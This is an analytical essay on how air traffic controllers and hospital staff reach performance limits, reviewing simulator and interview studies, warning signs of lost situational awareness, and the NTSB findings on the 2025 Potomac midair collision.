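Performance did not get worse in either run. Average delays shrank, and by the end of the second run, aircraft were arriving slightly early. Edwards and colleagues measured delay because controllers under pressure usually sacrifice efficiency before safety. The results therefore don't show whether controllers made more safety errors after the traffic fell, though the absence of longer delays makes a large after-effect less likely.

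The laboratory evidence for an after-effect is stronger. Cox-Fuenzalida's 2007 paper *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* reports an experiment in which 198 students listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard an odd, an even and another odd digit in a row, such as 7-8-3. The digits came every 0.8 seconds in the hard version and every two seconds in the easy one, but both versions had ten of these sequences every three minutes. After training and a baseline test at each speed, every student worked for nine minutes at one speed and then nine at the other, without a break.

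When students switched from the hard version to the easy one, they immediately did worse than their own baseline on the easy version, and they were still doing worse nine minutes later. Those who switched from easy to hard maintained their accuracy for six minutes, then declined in the last three. So a supervisor could be wrong to assume that the danger has passed once traffic drops.

Both groups were doing worse by the end, so they may simply have been tired. To check this, Cox-Fuenzalida had 37 more students work for 18 minutes at a single speed, and found no significant decline. But each follow-up group had fewer than 20 students, compared with about 100 per group in the main experiment. This made the margin of error more than twice as wide, so the follow-up could have missed a decline as large as the main experiment's. Tiredness is a less convincing explanation for the immediate drop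 after the switch to the easy version, because the students who switched the other way had been working just as long and showed no such drop.

It is also unclear why people would do worse when a task gets easier. The psychologist M. L. Matthews, who had found a similar effect lasting up to a minute in 1986, proposed that people carry on with the strategy that suited the harder task, which should make them respond too readily and give false alarms. Cox-Fuenzalida thought it more likely that people use the easier period to recover, which should make them miss signals. The students did both, but Cox-Fuenzalida still favoured recovery, reasoning that people who were trying too hard would be unlikely to miss more signals.

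Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the effect exists. Cox-Fuenzalida describes one from 1975 in which performance improved when signals began to arrive more slowly. *Hysteresis in mental workload and task performance* reports a driving-simulator experiment that combined lane changes with a memory task. The researchers expected an after-effect when demand fell from high to low but found none, though they did find one in workload elsewhere in the experiment.

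These experiments measured how people perform after a spell of hard work, which tests a weaker form of hysteresis than the one in the cusp model or the backlog model. None of them pushed people until they failed, so they can't show whether a controller who has lost the picture would recover once traffic fell.

### When several problems coincide

A traffic limit measured in a simulator applies to controllers in the condition they were in during the test. Suppose a rested controller with a good picture of the traffic can handle 18 aircraft, fatigue lowers this limit by two, and a poor picture lowers it by three. With 14 aircraft in the sector, either problem alone is harmless, because the limit is still 16 or 15. Both together lower it to 13, and the controller fails. Researchers who tested fatigue and a poor picture separately at 14 aircraft would conclude that neither matters.

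Edwards looked for such combined effects in an experiment for the 2013 thesis. Students controlled traffic in a simulated en-route sector and regularly rated their workload, fatigue, stress and arousal. Edwards measured awareness by how quickly they answered questions about the traffic. One measure of performance was how often the software warned that two aircraft were about to come too close. For each factor, Edwards split the students into a higher and a lower half, then compared combinations such as high workload with poor awareness.

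The results suggested that these factors can have a cumulative effect on performance. That is plausible, but the method can't easily separate the effects of these factors from differences in ability. A student who is bad at the task will probably feel busier, answer questions more slowly and trigger more warnings, without any of these causing the others. A stronger test would change the factors deliberately, for example by testing the same people both when rested and when short of sleep, at the same traffic level.

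Controllers do describe problems that compound. Edwards and Lee's *The influence of mental workload in causes of system degradation* reports what 12 retired controllers in California said had caused bad days at work. One recalled handling 17 or 18 aircraft in poor weather when maintenance staff took the radar out of service, and barely keeping a mental picture of the traffic. Another said of accumulating problems that "it never seems to be linear, it just goes a lot faster". Because the controllers were recalling memorable days, their accounts are better evidence that such days happen than of how performance declines as problems build up.

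Working in an unfamiliar sector could also make controllers reach their limit sooner. Controllers normally need a separate endorsement for each sector they work, which makes it hard to cover staff shortages. *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) tested software meant to predict which other sectors a controller could safely work. Seventeen controllers at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre each worked two 40-minute simulator runs in sectors they were endorsed for and three in sectors they were not. The scenarios included bad weather, military activity and emergencies.

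| Measure | Endorsed sector | Not endorsed, software predicts "able" | Not endorsed, software predicts "not able" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort needed (1–6) | 2.79 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Awareness of the traffic (0–6) | 5.54 | 4.39 | 4.08 |
| "I was able to work safely" (1–6) | 5.68 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| "I was able to work expeditiously" (1–6) | 5.50 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

The controllers felt less aware of the traffic in the unfamiliar sectors, and they thought the speed of the traffic flow had suffered more than safety. Their heart-rate variability, which tends to drop under stress, hardly changed. No safety event in any run was attributable to a controller. This is what we would expect if the controllers were adapting successfully, working harder and moving traffic more slowly but just as safely.

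However, the runs in unfamiliar sectors totalled only 34 hours. Having no safety events in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one every 11 hours, which would be alarming in a real control centre. The study also didn't find the controllers' limits. Results in the sectors that the software had ruled out were much the same as in those it had approved, and Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that the software may have been too cautious.

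### Errors in real traffic

Records from real control rooms cover far more hours than any simulator study, but serious errors are rare in them. The FAA used the term "operational error" for a controller's mistake that led to a loss of separation. According to Homola, US controllers committed 681 of the more serious kinds in 2005, when they were handling roughly 46 million aircraft a year. That is about one error for every 68,000 aircraft.

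Many of these errors happen when traffic is not heavy. The National Research Council describes a Canadian review of 217 incidents that found most errors occurred in low-complexity traffic, and it notes similar results for US controllers. A study by Endsley and Rodgers appeared to show that errors increase with workload, at least when workload is high.

These findings don't conflict, because controllers spend much more time in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic. Suppose controllers make one error per 100 hours in moderate traffic and one per 25 hours in heavy traffic. In a sector with 900 hours of moderate traffic and 100 hours of heavy traffic, they will make nine errors in moderate traffic and four in heavy traffic. More than two-thirds of the errors happen in moderate traffic, although the hourly error rate is four times as high in heavy traffic. To measure the risk, researchers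 need to know how many hours controllers worked at each traffic level, as well as how many errors they made.

Light traffic may also carry some risk. The National Research Council points out that staying vigilant when little is happening is boring but takes considerable effort, so a low task load doesn't guarantee a low workload. Errors in a quiet sector therefore may not be due to chance, and error rates could be higher in both light and heavy traffic than in moderate traffic.

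Air traffic managers also try to keep sectors from reaching the traffic levels that would be most informative. They delay departures when too many aircraft are heading for the same airport, and supervisors split busy sectors or add a second controller. If controllers in a sector would start to fail at 20 aircraft and managers never allow more than 16, decades of records will contain no sign of the threshold.

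These limits also distort comparisons between sectors. Managers presumably set lower limits for sectors with difficult traffic, so 12 aircraft in a hard sector may be as risky as 18 in an easy one. Errors could then appear unrelated to the number of aircraft, even if adding aircraft makes every sector more dangerous. The National Research Council calls the predicted decline in performance beyond a controller's capacity "somewhat elusive" in operational settings. Since managers try to keep controllers from exceeding their capacity, the absence of such a decline from the records is weak evidence that performance would decline gradually.

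### Hospitals that fill up

Hospitals have less control over how many people arrive, so their records include more time near saturation. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, studied the records of 82,280 patients with one of six high-mortality conditions, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. They compared patients' survival in the first week with how full their department had been, and estimated that the risk of death began to rise once occupancy passed 92.5%. About 17% of the patients had experienced occupancy above that level, and high occupancy accounted for an estimated one in seven deaths among them.

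Kuntz and colleagues propose an explanation that closely resembles the account of controllers running out of adaptations. Managers respond to rising occupancy with measures such as calling in extra staff. Once they have used up these measures, ward staff have to ration their attention, and stress makes them more prone to error.

This is better evidence of a threshold in real work than anything in the air traffic records, but it has limits. The 92.5% figure comes from pooling many departments, and a particular department may have a higher or lower threshold, or none. Occupancy doesn't measure how much work each patient needs, and patients who arrive when a hospital is full may be sicker in ways the records don't capture. "Tipping point" also has a weaker meaning here than in Rudolph and Repenning's model. It marks the occupancy at which risk starts to rise, and doesn't imply that a ward remains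 dangerous after occupancy falls.

Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017), in *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, used two years of records from 203 Californian hospitals to study how long patients stayed. As occupancy rose from a low level, stays first became longer. They then became shorter, as one would expect if staff were working faster or sending people home sooner. Beyond a high level of occupancy, stays became longer again, apparently because hospitals could not speed up any further.

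Longer stays in a full hospital are worrying because they keep beds occupied and make the hospital even fuller, much like the feedback in the backlog model. But we can't tell from the length of a stay why it grew. Doctors and nurses may have slowed down under stress, or they may have worked as fast as ever while their patients waited for a scan, as in an ordinary waiting line.

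## What signs appear before a controller loses the picture?

Hospital records suggest that full wards become dangerous, but they don't show what warning signs a colleague on the ward could have noticed beforehand. In air traffic control, researchers have asked the people most likely to notice such signs.

Tamsyn Edwards, whose thesis examined how workload, fatigue and other problems combine, led two interview studies on the signs that a controller is nearing a limit. *Identifying Markers of Performance Decline in Air Traffic Controllers* is based on hour-long interviews with 22 en-route controllers at the Maastricht centre. *Behavioral Indicators in Air Traffic Control*, a later study, is based on hour-long interviews with 65 controllers at three US facilities: 23 from a tower, 22 from approach control and 20 from en-route control.

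Accounts of the Maastricht study disagree about its size. Edwards and Kirwan's *Working on the edge of performance* gives 23 participants, and the paper on the US interviews gives 20. None of the accounts explains the difference. The most reliable figure is probably 22, because the age and nationality breakdowns in Edwards's thesis both add up to that number.

All the Maastricht controllers and 64 of the 65 Americans said they knew of such signs from their own control rooms. The exception was a trainee three months out of the academy.

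### Signs in heavy traffic

The two groups described much the same signs, and those the American group described differed little between towers, approach control and en-route control. The table groups the main signs of high workload.

| Type of sign | Examples |
|---|---|
| Thinking | Calls come as a surprise; the next steps are unclear; the mind races; attention narrows to one problem |
| Way of working | Reacts instead of planning; has no backup plan; plans fewer minutes ahead |
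| Results | Misses actions; mixes up call signs; overlooks aircraft; can't see simple solutions |
| Sights and sounds | Repeated "say again"; fast or loud speech; a red face; fidgeting; loud typing; no reply to the colleague alongside |

Controllers took it as a warning sign when a colleague kept asking pilots to "say again", meaning repeat a message, or when pilots kept saying it to a colleague who was talking too fast. Some controllers under pressure also stop hearing readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller. This gives them less to listen to, but they lose one way of catching errors.

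Controllers in NASA's traffic test, who took on more aircraft until they lost the picture, had named similar signs. Lee and colleagues list late handovers, trouble finding aircraft that have just called in, reacting instead of planning, not knowing where the aircraft are, being startled by the situation, and giving up on service to pilots. During training, one controller was startled to notice an aircraft for the first time when it was already in the middle of the sector and heading toward another aircraft, which happened to be at a different altitude.

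Some of these signs come too late to be warnings. A controller who doesn't know where the aircraft are has already lost the picture. A late handover or a missed call usually does little harm, so it can still be a warning of something worse. Planning four minutes ahead instead of ten probably comes earlier, but a colleague can't see it directly.

Controllers also treat a colleague's adaptations as signs of trouble. One said that people who are being extra careful presumably feel they need to be. But a controller who hasn't noticed the trouble may look more relaxed than one in equal trouble who has noticed and is dealing with it. The controller who commented on extra care had also learned to concentrate harder when things seemed to be going fine. The NASA participants likewise said that a controller one request away from overload may feel fine.

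### Losing the picture and having lost it

Both groups said that controllers lose the picture gradually in heavy traffic. A controller falls a few steps behind, misses a call, then misses another and is unsure who is calling. The controller may catch up without consequences, or the problems may keep growing. The interviewees therefore distinguished losing the picture from having lost it. The Maastricht controllers gave these signs for each.

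| | Losing the picture | Having lost the picture |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller experiences | Difficulty setting priorities; still thinking while giving an instruction; narrowed attention; low confidence | Everything is a surprise; no plan; no visible solution; panic |
| What a colleague can observe | Slow work; running behind; less planning ahead; missed calls | Head zigzagging across the screen; silence; jumping between aircraft; unsafe or unexpected instructions |

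This description resembles the backlog model, in which unfinished work slows a person down and so creates more unfinished work. One Maastricht controller said that after you start to miss things, "it gets exponentially busier and then you can't catch up anymore". The description also fits a sudden drop in safety, because aircraft may stay properly separated while the controller is losing the picture but has not yet lost it.

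The interviews don't establish how long a controller takes to lose the picture, so it is unclear whether a supervisor would have time to send help. The boundary between high workload and a lost picture is also less clear than the table suggests. The Maastricht controllers named reactive control as a sign of both, so a colleague who sees it can't be sure whether the controller has already lost the picture.

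At Maastricht, two people work a sector together. An executive controller talks to the pilots, and a coordinating controller plans ahead and deals with neighbouring sectors. When the executive controller starts to fall behind, the coordinating controller can check each instruction, offer hints and cut the flow of arriving traffic. If the executive controller has lost the picture, the coordinating controller may have to dictate what to do step by step.

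The interviewees said that rebuilding the picture is difficult, especially in heavy traffic. This is weak evidence that performance stays low after a collapse, which the simulator experiments did not test. The interviews don't show whether performance would stay low because of the controller's own state or because of the backlog of work.

### Sudden loss in light traffic

In light traffic, by contrast, controllers said they often lost the picture instantly. One at Maastricht described relaxing over a sandwich with a colleague after dealing with some traffic, then discovering they had both forgotten an aircraft. An American controller approved a tanker aircraft's request for an extra-long leg, started chatting, and then found the plane 20 miles past where it should have been.

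The loss may have seemed "instantaneous" only because the controllers discovered it suddenly. They had presumably stopped thinking about those aircraft some time earlier, but so little else was happening that nothing went wrong in the meantime to alert them.

The interviewees named signs of trouble in light traffic, such as sitting back, chatting, looking away from the screen and letting a conflict develop for longer. Some controllers create complicated situations to relieve boredom, or grant shortcuts that put aircraft in unfamiliar places. But people sit back and chat on most quiet shifts, so these signs don't help much in predicting when an error is coming. This is a serious gap because many controller errors happen in light or moderate traffic, and a supervisor who watches only for overload will miss them.

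Controllers also considered the minutes after a rush risky, because people relax and lose concentration. This fits Cox-Fuenzalida's finding that students did worse right after a hard task became easy.

### Who notices

Both groups said that signs are easier to see in a colleague than in oneself. One likely reason is that noticing them takes attention, and an overloaded controller has little left. Several people at Maastricht said that executive controllers become less aware of their own state when they are busy. The colleague alongside has more attention to spare and can compare the controller's behaviour with how they normally work.

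Edwards and colleagues describe a series of chances to catch the problem. The controller may feel uncomfortable and change methods. If not, the controller may notice an outward sign such as "say again", or a colleague may notice and step in. Performance is most likely to suffer when neither notices anything.

Trainees have fewer of these chances. Nobody formally teaches the signs, so controllers learn them from their own close calls and seldom discuss them. Even among the qualified controllers at Maastricht, three of the 22 could only "sense" that they were near a limit, without knowing how they sensed it. Teaching trainees a common list might help, and 19 of the 22 liked the idea of sharing signs.

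However, a common list of signs can't replace knowing the person. The Maastricht controllers agreed that a change in the pitch of someone's voice is a sign of difficulty, but said that it rises in some people and falls in others. They also named both louder and quieter speech as signs of stress. A supervisor new to a control room may therefore notice that a controller is speaking loudly without knowing whether that is unusual for them.

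Supervisors in the NASA test said part of their job was to recognise when someone had reached a limit and send relief or help in time. They relied on cues such as body language and speech. According to Edwards, the Maastricht controllers took missed actions and repeated self-corrections more seriously than a red face or fidgeting, which they did not think meant a colleague was close to failing.

### How good is the evidence?

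The interviews show which signs controllers remember and look for, but not how often a failure follows those signs. Suppose controllers lose the picture in 10 of 1,000 busy half-hours, and fast speech comes before nine of those failures but also occurs in 198 (20%) of the other 990 half-hours. Controllers could truthfully say that fast speech comes before nearly every failure, but no failure would occur in 96% of the half-hours with fast speech.

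A sign this unreliable could still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. A coordinating controller who hears fast speech can pay closer attention, whereas a supervisor who splits the sector needs another controller.

Neither study counted false alarms or failures that came without a sign. Such counts would be hard to make in a working control room, because a controller who notices a sign usually acts on it. If that prevents a failure, the sign looks like a false alarm. Recall is also biased towards finding signs, because a controller who has lost the picture will search the preceding minutes for an explanation and may give weight to things that happen every day.

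The agreement among controllers is weaker evidence than it looks. Edwards and Kirwan report that all 23 controllers described every sign in their tables, but the interviewer had given everyone the same examples of signs in the questions. In their proposal for the US interviews, NASA/FAA (2016) promised to count how many controllers named each sign, but the published paper omits these counts. A union representative also sat in on every US interview, which may have reassured some controllers and made others more guarded.

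Edwards had already tried observing signs directly, in the thesis experiment in which 29 students controlled simulated traffic. The Maastricht controllers later named only 15 of the 52 behaviours Edwards analysed. Sitting forward varied most with traffic. Edwards recorded it 178 and 161 times in the two busy periods, and 36 to 55 times in each of the three quiet ones. But sitting forward shows only that traffic is heavy, which a supervisor can already see on the radar.

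Controllers forgot aircraft more often in periods when the software gave more warnings that aircraft were about to come too close. That correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only five data points, one for each period of traffic. Edwards also tested hundreds of such correlations, so some would look strong by chance.

A better test would be to film controllers in a simulator as traffic rises past each person's limit, with no help available. Observers who did not know how a run ended would record the signs and when they appeared. They would also need to watch many runs with heavy but manageable traffic, to learn how often the same signs appear when no breakdown follows.

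### Could instruments do better?

Measuring workload wouldn't depend on a colleague noticing that a controller is in trouble. The simplest method is to ask controllers to rate their own workload every few minutes, but struggling controllers sometimes give low ratings.

Asking about the traffic instead can also mislead. Edwards's experiment counted quick answers as a sign of a good picture. But students in busy periods answered as fast as they could to get back to the aircraft, without caring whether they were right, so someone losing the picture could have scored well.

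Researchers can also give people a small second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. According to Hockey's theory, people tend to protect their main task, so the second task should suffer first. Howard, Innes and colleagues (2021), in *Using Past and Present Indicators of Human Workload*, used this method while people tracked several moving objects on a screen. They found strong evidence linking changes in a person's workload to that person's performance, even after accounting for task difficulty and past performance.

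Asking a busy controller to press a button for every light would be impractical, but some of the controller's existing tasks could serve the same purpose. For example, a control centre's computers can record how long a controller takes to accept an aircraft from the neighbouring sector. Late handovers were among the signs from the NASA test, and students in Edwards's experiment took longer to accept aircraft when they rated their workload higher. An alarm based on this delay would have to allow for controllers who deliberately postpone a handover.

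Another measure from the NASA test shows why a single alarm level for all controllers would fail. The software logged how often each controller displayed an aircraft's route or adjusted its label, which helps them keep track of traffic. In all three sectors, one controller did this less in unmanageable traffic than at the maximum workable level. But the other controller did it less than the first throughout, so a low count could mean overload in one person and normal work in the other.

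Bodily signals vary between people too. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 14 experienced F-16 pilots flew a simulated mission. They reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but measures of their brain activity, heart rate and skin explained only 2.2% of the variance in how hard they felt they were working. The experimenters attributed this partly to differences between pilots, the pilots' ways of managing workload, and the small differences in difficulty between conditions.

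Measuring workload may be the wrong aim. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* recommends looking for the mental states that precede a decline in performance, such as mind wandering, giving up effort, or persisting with a plan that no longer works. The interviews suggest a way to apply this to eye movements. A controller who is losing the picture narrows attention to one problem, then looks all over the screen once the picture is lost. If the eyes follow the same pattern, their range would shrink and then widen, and an alarm that detects only a narrow gaze would switch off just as the controller lost the picture.

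Another approach is to predict a controller's state from upcoming traffic. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from CODA, a European research project. The system assesses the controller's present state, forecasts upcoming tasks from current traffic, and estimates their effect on workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance. It can then hand some of the work to a digital assistant.

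Accurate forecasts could give a supervisor the minutes needed to brief a helper. But the system is at an early stage, level 2 of 9 on the technology readiness scale. After simulations with expert controllers, Cañas and colleagues say only that the results partially validate the model's initial settings. The system also forecasts only high workload. To predict that a controller will lose the picture, it would need information about which adaptations the controller has left.

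### Slower recovery as a warning

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Van Beers and colleagues explain that researchers have found this effect, called critical slowing down, in the climate and in living things. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2026), they used it to detect approaching instability in drones without a model of how each drone worked. If it also occurs in controllers, a supervisor could get a warning without knowing any controller's limit in advance.

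The backlog model shows how this might work. Suppose a brief surge leaves 18 extra interruptions for the person who can resolve at most 12 a minute. Clearing them takes 9 minutes if 10 new ones arrive each minute, 18 minutes if 11 arrive, and 36 if 11.5 arrive. But recovery would slow just as much in an ordinary waiting line with the same capacity, which has no tipping point. Slow recovery would therefore be a sign that a person has little capacity left, but not that they are about to collapse.

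In the cusp model, the warning sign, slower recovery from small disturbances, comes late. The model's equation describes only where performance settles, so we assume that degradation, y, moves towards that level at a speed of a + by − y³, where a is the load. A small disturbance then shrinks at a rate of 3y² − b. With b at 3, this rate is 6 at a load of zero, about 4 at a load of 1, about 1.2 at 1.9, and zero at 2, where performance jumps. Recovery therefore takes about one and a half times as long at a load of 1 as at zero load, and about five times as long at 1.9.

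Evidence from people is mixed. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* describes a man with a history of depression who recorded his mood ten times a day. His mood showed critical slowing down before he relapsed. Among 122 young adults who kept daily records for six months, the same method correctly predicted how symptoms would change in only about one in four or five.

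*Predicting Resilience Losses in Dyadic Team Performance* (Hill, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on 42 pairs of people doing a rhythmic pointing task together. The researchers found the point in each session where the average score changed most. For 14 pairs, that change was a decline. When a system recovers slowly, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, but only three of the 14 pairs showed this pattern. In 11 of the 14, the scores and the complexity of the pair's movements both fluctuated more around the decline.

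Larger fluctuations may therefore be a better sign than slower recovery, but this experiment doesn't show that they give a warning. Hill and colleagues looked at 25 measurements on either side of each change, so some of the increase may have come after the decline. Six of the 28 pairs who improved also showed the same combination of fluctuations. Even scores that vary only by chance have a point of largest change, so some of the declines may not have been real breakdowns.

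These results don't establish that slower recovery is a warning sign in controllers, and pointing at targets is very different from managing traffic. Researchers could test this in a simulator by having a pilot make the same small request every few minutes and timing how long the controller takes to get back on schedule. The traffic would have to stay steady long enough to measure each recovery, which real traffic seldom does.

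### A cue that text messages remove

New equipment can take away the signs that controllers know. Edwards and Kirwan warn that people need time to discover new ones, so a control room may have few familiar signs to watch for just after it changes its methods. For example, text messages between controllers and aircraft make mishearing less likely, but they remove the fast speech and mixed-up call signs that a colleague might overhear.

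One Maastricht controller used to rely on pilots for a warning. As traffic built up, the controller would start talking faster without realising it, until somebody said "say again". The controller would then slow down, and everything was fine again. A pilot who receives an instruction as text can read it however rushed the controller is, so has no reason to ask for it again.

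## Did the 2025 Washington midair collision come with warning?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. One tower controller was responsible for both aircraft, and he had begun to feel overwhelmed 10 to 15 minutes before the collision.

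The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, did not treat the controller's workload as the main cause. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), first lists the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. It groups this with the FAA's failure to regularly review such routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision. The report then lists the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, in which someone keeps two aircraft apart by watching them. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to do this effectively as a cause.

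The NTSB turns to the tower team only after that. It found that the high workload of two combined positions had degraded the team's performance and its awareness of the traffic, and that the team had no process for assessing risks as they arose. As a result, the team prioritized tasks poorly, gave inadequate traffic advisories and issued no safety alert to either crew. The last cause it listed was the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be off, which led the Army crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

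The NTSB also listed five contributing factors: the limits of the collision-warning equipment on both aircraft; an unsustainable arrival rate, growing traffic and airline schedules that regularly strained the tower's staff; the Army's incomplete safety management system; the FAA's failure to adopt earlier NTSB recommendations and follow its own safety management system; and poor data sharing between the organisations involved.

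### Twenty minutes in the tower

The tower had one position for takeoffs and landings and another for helicopters passing through. A supervisor had combined them at 3:40 p.m., and the controller took over both at 7:28. In the 20 minutes before the collision, he was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft, including some on the ground.

| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
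| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The controller told investigators he was starting to feel "a little overwhelmed" around the time of the first peak. One or two helicopters then left, and he found the traffic manageable. He had considered asking for someone else to take the helicopters, and said he would have asked if he had received two more.

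The crew of Flight 5342 called the tower a little under five minutes before the collision. They were heading for runway 1, where other airplanes were waiting for a gap between arrivals to take off. To make a gap, the controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead, and they agreed. Controllers at the airport routinely did this to keep both arrivals and departures moving, but the approach to runway 33 took the jet across the helicopter route.

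About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied almost immediately that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one. Because of poor radio reception, the crew also missed the word "circling", which might have told them that the jet would turn towards their route.

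In the last two minutes before the collision, the controller and six of his aircraft exchanged 29 transmissions. He cleared an airliner for immediate takeoff so it would be out of the way before Flight 5342 landed, and he also handled an Air Force helicopter and a medical helicopter. He had averaged about 4.5 transmissions a minute earlier in the evening, but that rose to about 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes.

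A conflict alert, a computer warning that two aircraft may come too close, began 26 seconds before impact. About six seconds later, with the alert sounding in the background, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

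### Leaving separation to the pilots

Under visual separation, a pilot agrees to stay clear of another aircraft by sight, and no minimum distance applies. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least a mile and a half apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Because the helicopter routes ran so close to the approach paths, those distances would often have required controllers to hold helicopters and sometimes to make airliners break off a landing, which would have added to the controllers' workload. A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots for separation "99% of the time".

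Some controllers leave more space between aircraft when they are busy, but the controllers in Washington reduced their workload by accepting less space. They also gave up an independent check, because a controller who trusts the pilot to watch the other aircraft has less reason to watch it too. If the pilot is looking at the wrong airplane, neither the pilot nor the controller may notice the mistake until the two aircraft are very close.

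Pilots' reports of traffic in sight were also less reliable than controllers assumed. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before seeing it, when he knew it was no threat, because the tower might otherwise make him wait. In November 2024, inspectors heard a controller tell approaching airplanes that helicopters had them in sight, though the helicopter crews had not yet said so.

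Washington's controllers used visual separation in light and heavy traffic alike, so a supervisor could not tell from its use how busy they were. Because they already relied on it in light traffic, they also had nothing further to switch to when more aircraft arrived.

The route had produced years of warnings. According to WFDD's *Plane Crash*, an NTSB analysis found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Yet the national Aviation Safety Reporting System held only 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters there from 1988 to 2024. Anyone who relied on those reports would have badly underestimated the danger.

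### Why nobody split the positions

The tower had enough staff to split the positions, as three qualified controllers and a trainee were on a break elsewhere in the facility. Under its procedures, the helicopter position should normally have its own controller until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine the positions at his discretion. That day the two had been separate for only about an hour and 20 minutes. Some controllers preferred to combine them because they then didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. Supervisors used to have to log their reason for combining the positions, but a 2024 revision dropped that rule, and the NTSB thought this made supervisors less likely to consider the risk.

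The tower's procedures and training documents gave controllers no guidance on when or how to ask for relief, so this controller set his own limit based on the number of helicopters. He had five at the first peak, when he was thinking about asking. If his limit was two more than that, he would have asked at seven, but he had only five again at the end. Most of the later growth in traffic came from airplanes, which increased from four to seven in about five and a half minutes. His rule would therefore not have prompted him to ask for relief even when he had 12 aircraft.

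The supervisor could also have split the positions without waiting for a request. He was listening to the controller's transmissions on a loudspeaker, so he could have heard them become more frequent. But he told investigators that the tower had been handling "one helicopter at a time" in the last hour, although the controller had between three and five at each of the counts above. He had been working for more than four hours without leaving the tower cab, the last two hours and 25 minutes as supervisor. Under their union contract, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the contract does not cover supervisors.

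The NTSB concluded that long hours and complacency had probably made the supervisor less alert. It cites an experiment in which people doing a simulated air traffic task took longer to notice complex conflicts after 90 minutes. The explanation is plausible but partly circular, because the NTSB also treats his failure to notice the traffic as a sign of reduced alertness. He may simply have thought the evening was quiet. On scales from 1 to 5, he rated the traffic volume 3 and its complexity 2, while the controller rated the volume 4 and the complexity 3 or 4. Ten minutes before the collision, the supervisor had also agreed to drop the tower's request for four miles between arriving airplanes. (Flight 5342 was already in sequence by then, so this did not cause its spacing.)

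A third person, the assistant controller, was there partly to watch for conflicts. Just before the collision she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, a task the NTSB said could have waited.

Frequent alerts may also have dulled the team's attention. Wilson (2026) raises this concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the investigators' presentation on human performance. A conflict alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half hour, and earlier research cited by the NTSB estimated that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts. The system also presents every alert the same way, however serious the conflict.

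Desensitisation doesn't explain much about the controller's own response, though. He reacted about six seconds after the alert began, and spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The bigger problem was that he asked the helicopter crew a question instead of issuing the safety alert that FAA procedures called for, which would have given the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB thought the question took less mental effort. He gave the jet's crew no warning at all. Desensitisation better explains why the supervisor did not remember the alert.

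### Overload or misplaced trust?

On one reading, the controller had a useful warning. He felt overloaded about 13 minutes before the collision, which would have left time to call a colleague back from a break and brief them. Unlike fast speech or missed calls, the feeling was apparent only to him, and he dismissed it once a helicopter left and traffic eased.

The controller doesn't seem to have felt overloaded again, which weakens this reading. The NTSB thought he probably did, reasoning that 12 aircraft would affect him at least as much as 10. But he recalled his workload falling around the time of the collision, even though the number of aircraft and the rate of radio calls were both rising. He may have misjudged his own state, as the struggling controllers at Atlantic City apparently did, or he may have been coping.

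The controller may instead have crossed a threshold in the last two minutes. A warning would then have helped little, because nobody could have fetched and briefed a colleague in time. Some details fit a growing backlog. The Air Force helicopter waited roughly half a minute for clearance, the medical helicopter waited 40 seconds, and an inbound airliner called three times. However, some of those calls overlapped with others, and the waits mean little without a comparison from a calmer part of the evening. The controller was also still managing takeoffs and landings in a workable order, so there is no clear sign of a general collapse.

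The controller's most serious omission before the alert was not telling Flight 5342 about the helicopter. He said he had meant to go back and do it but had other priorities. The extra traffic probably kept him from returning to it, but habit may have contributed as much as workload. In June 2023, inspectors had seen many cases at the same tower in which helicopters flew close to arriving airplanes and controllers told neither crew.

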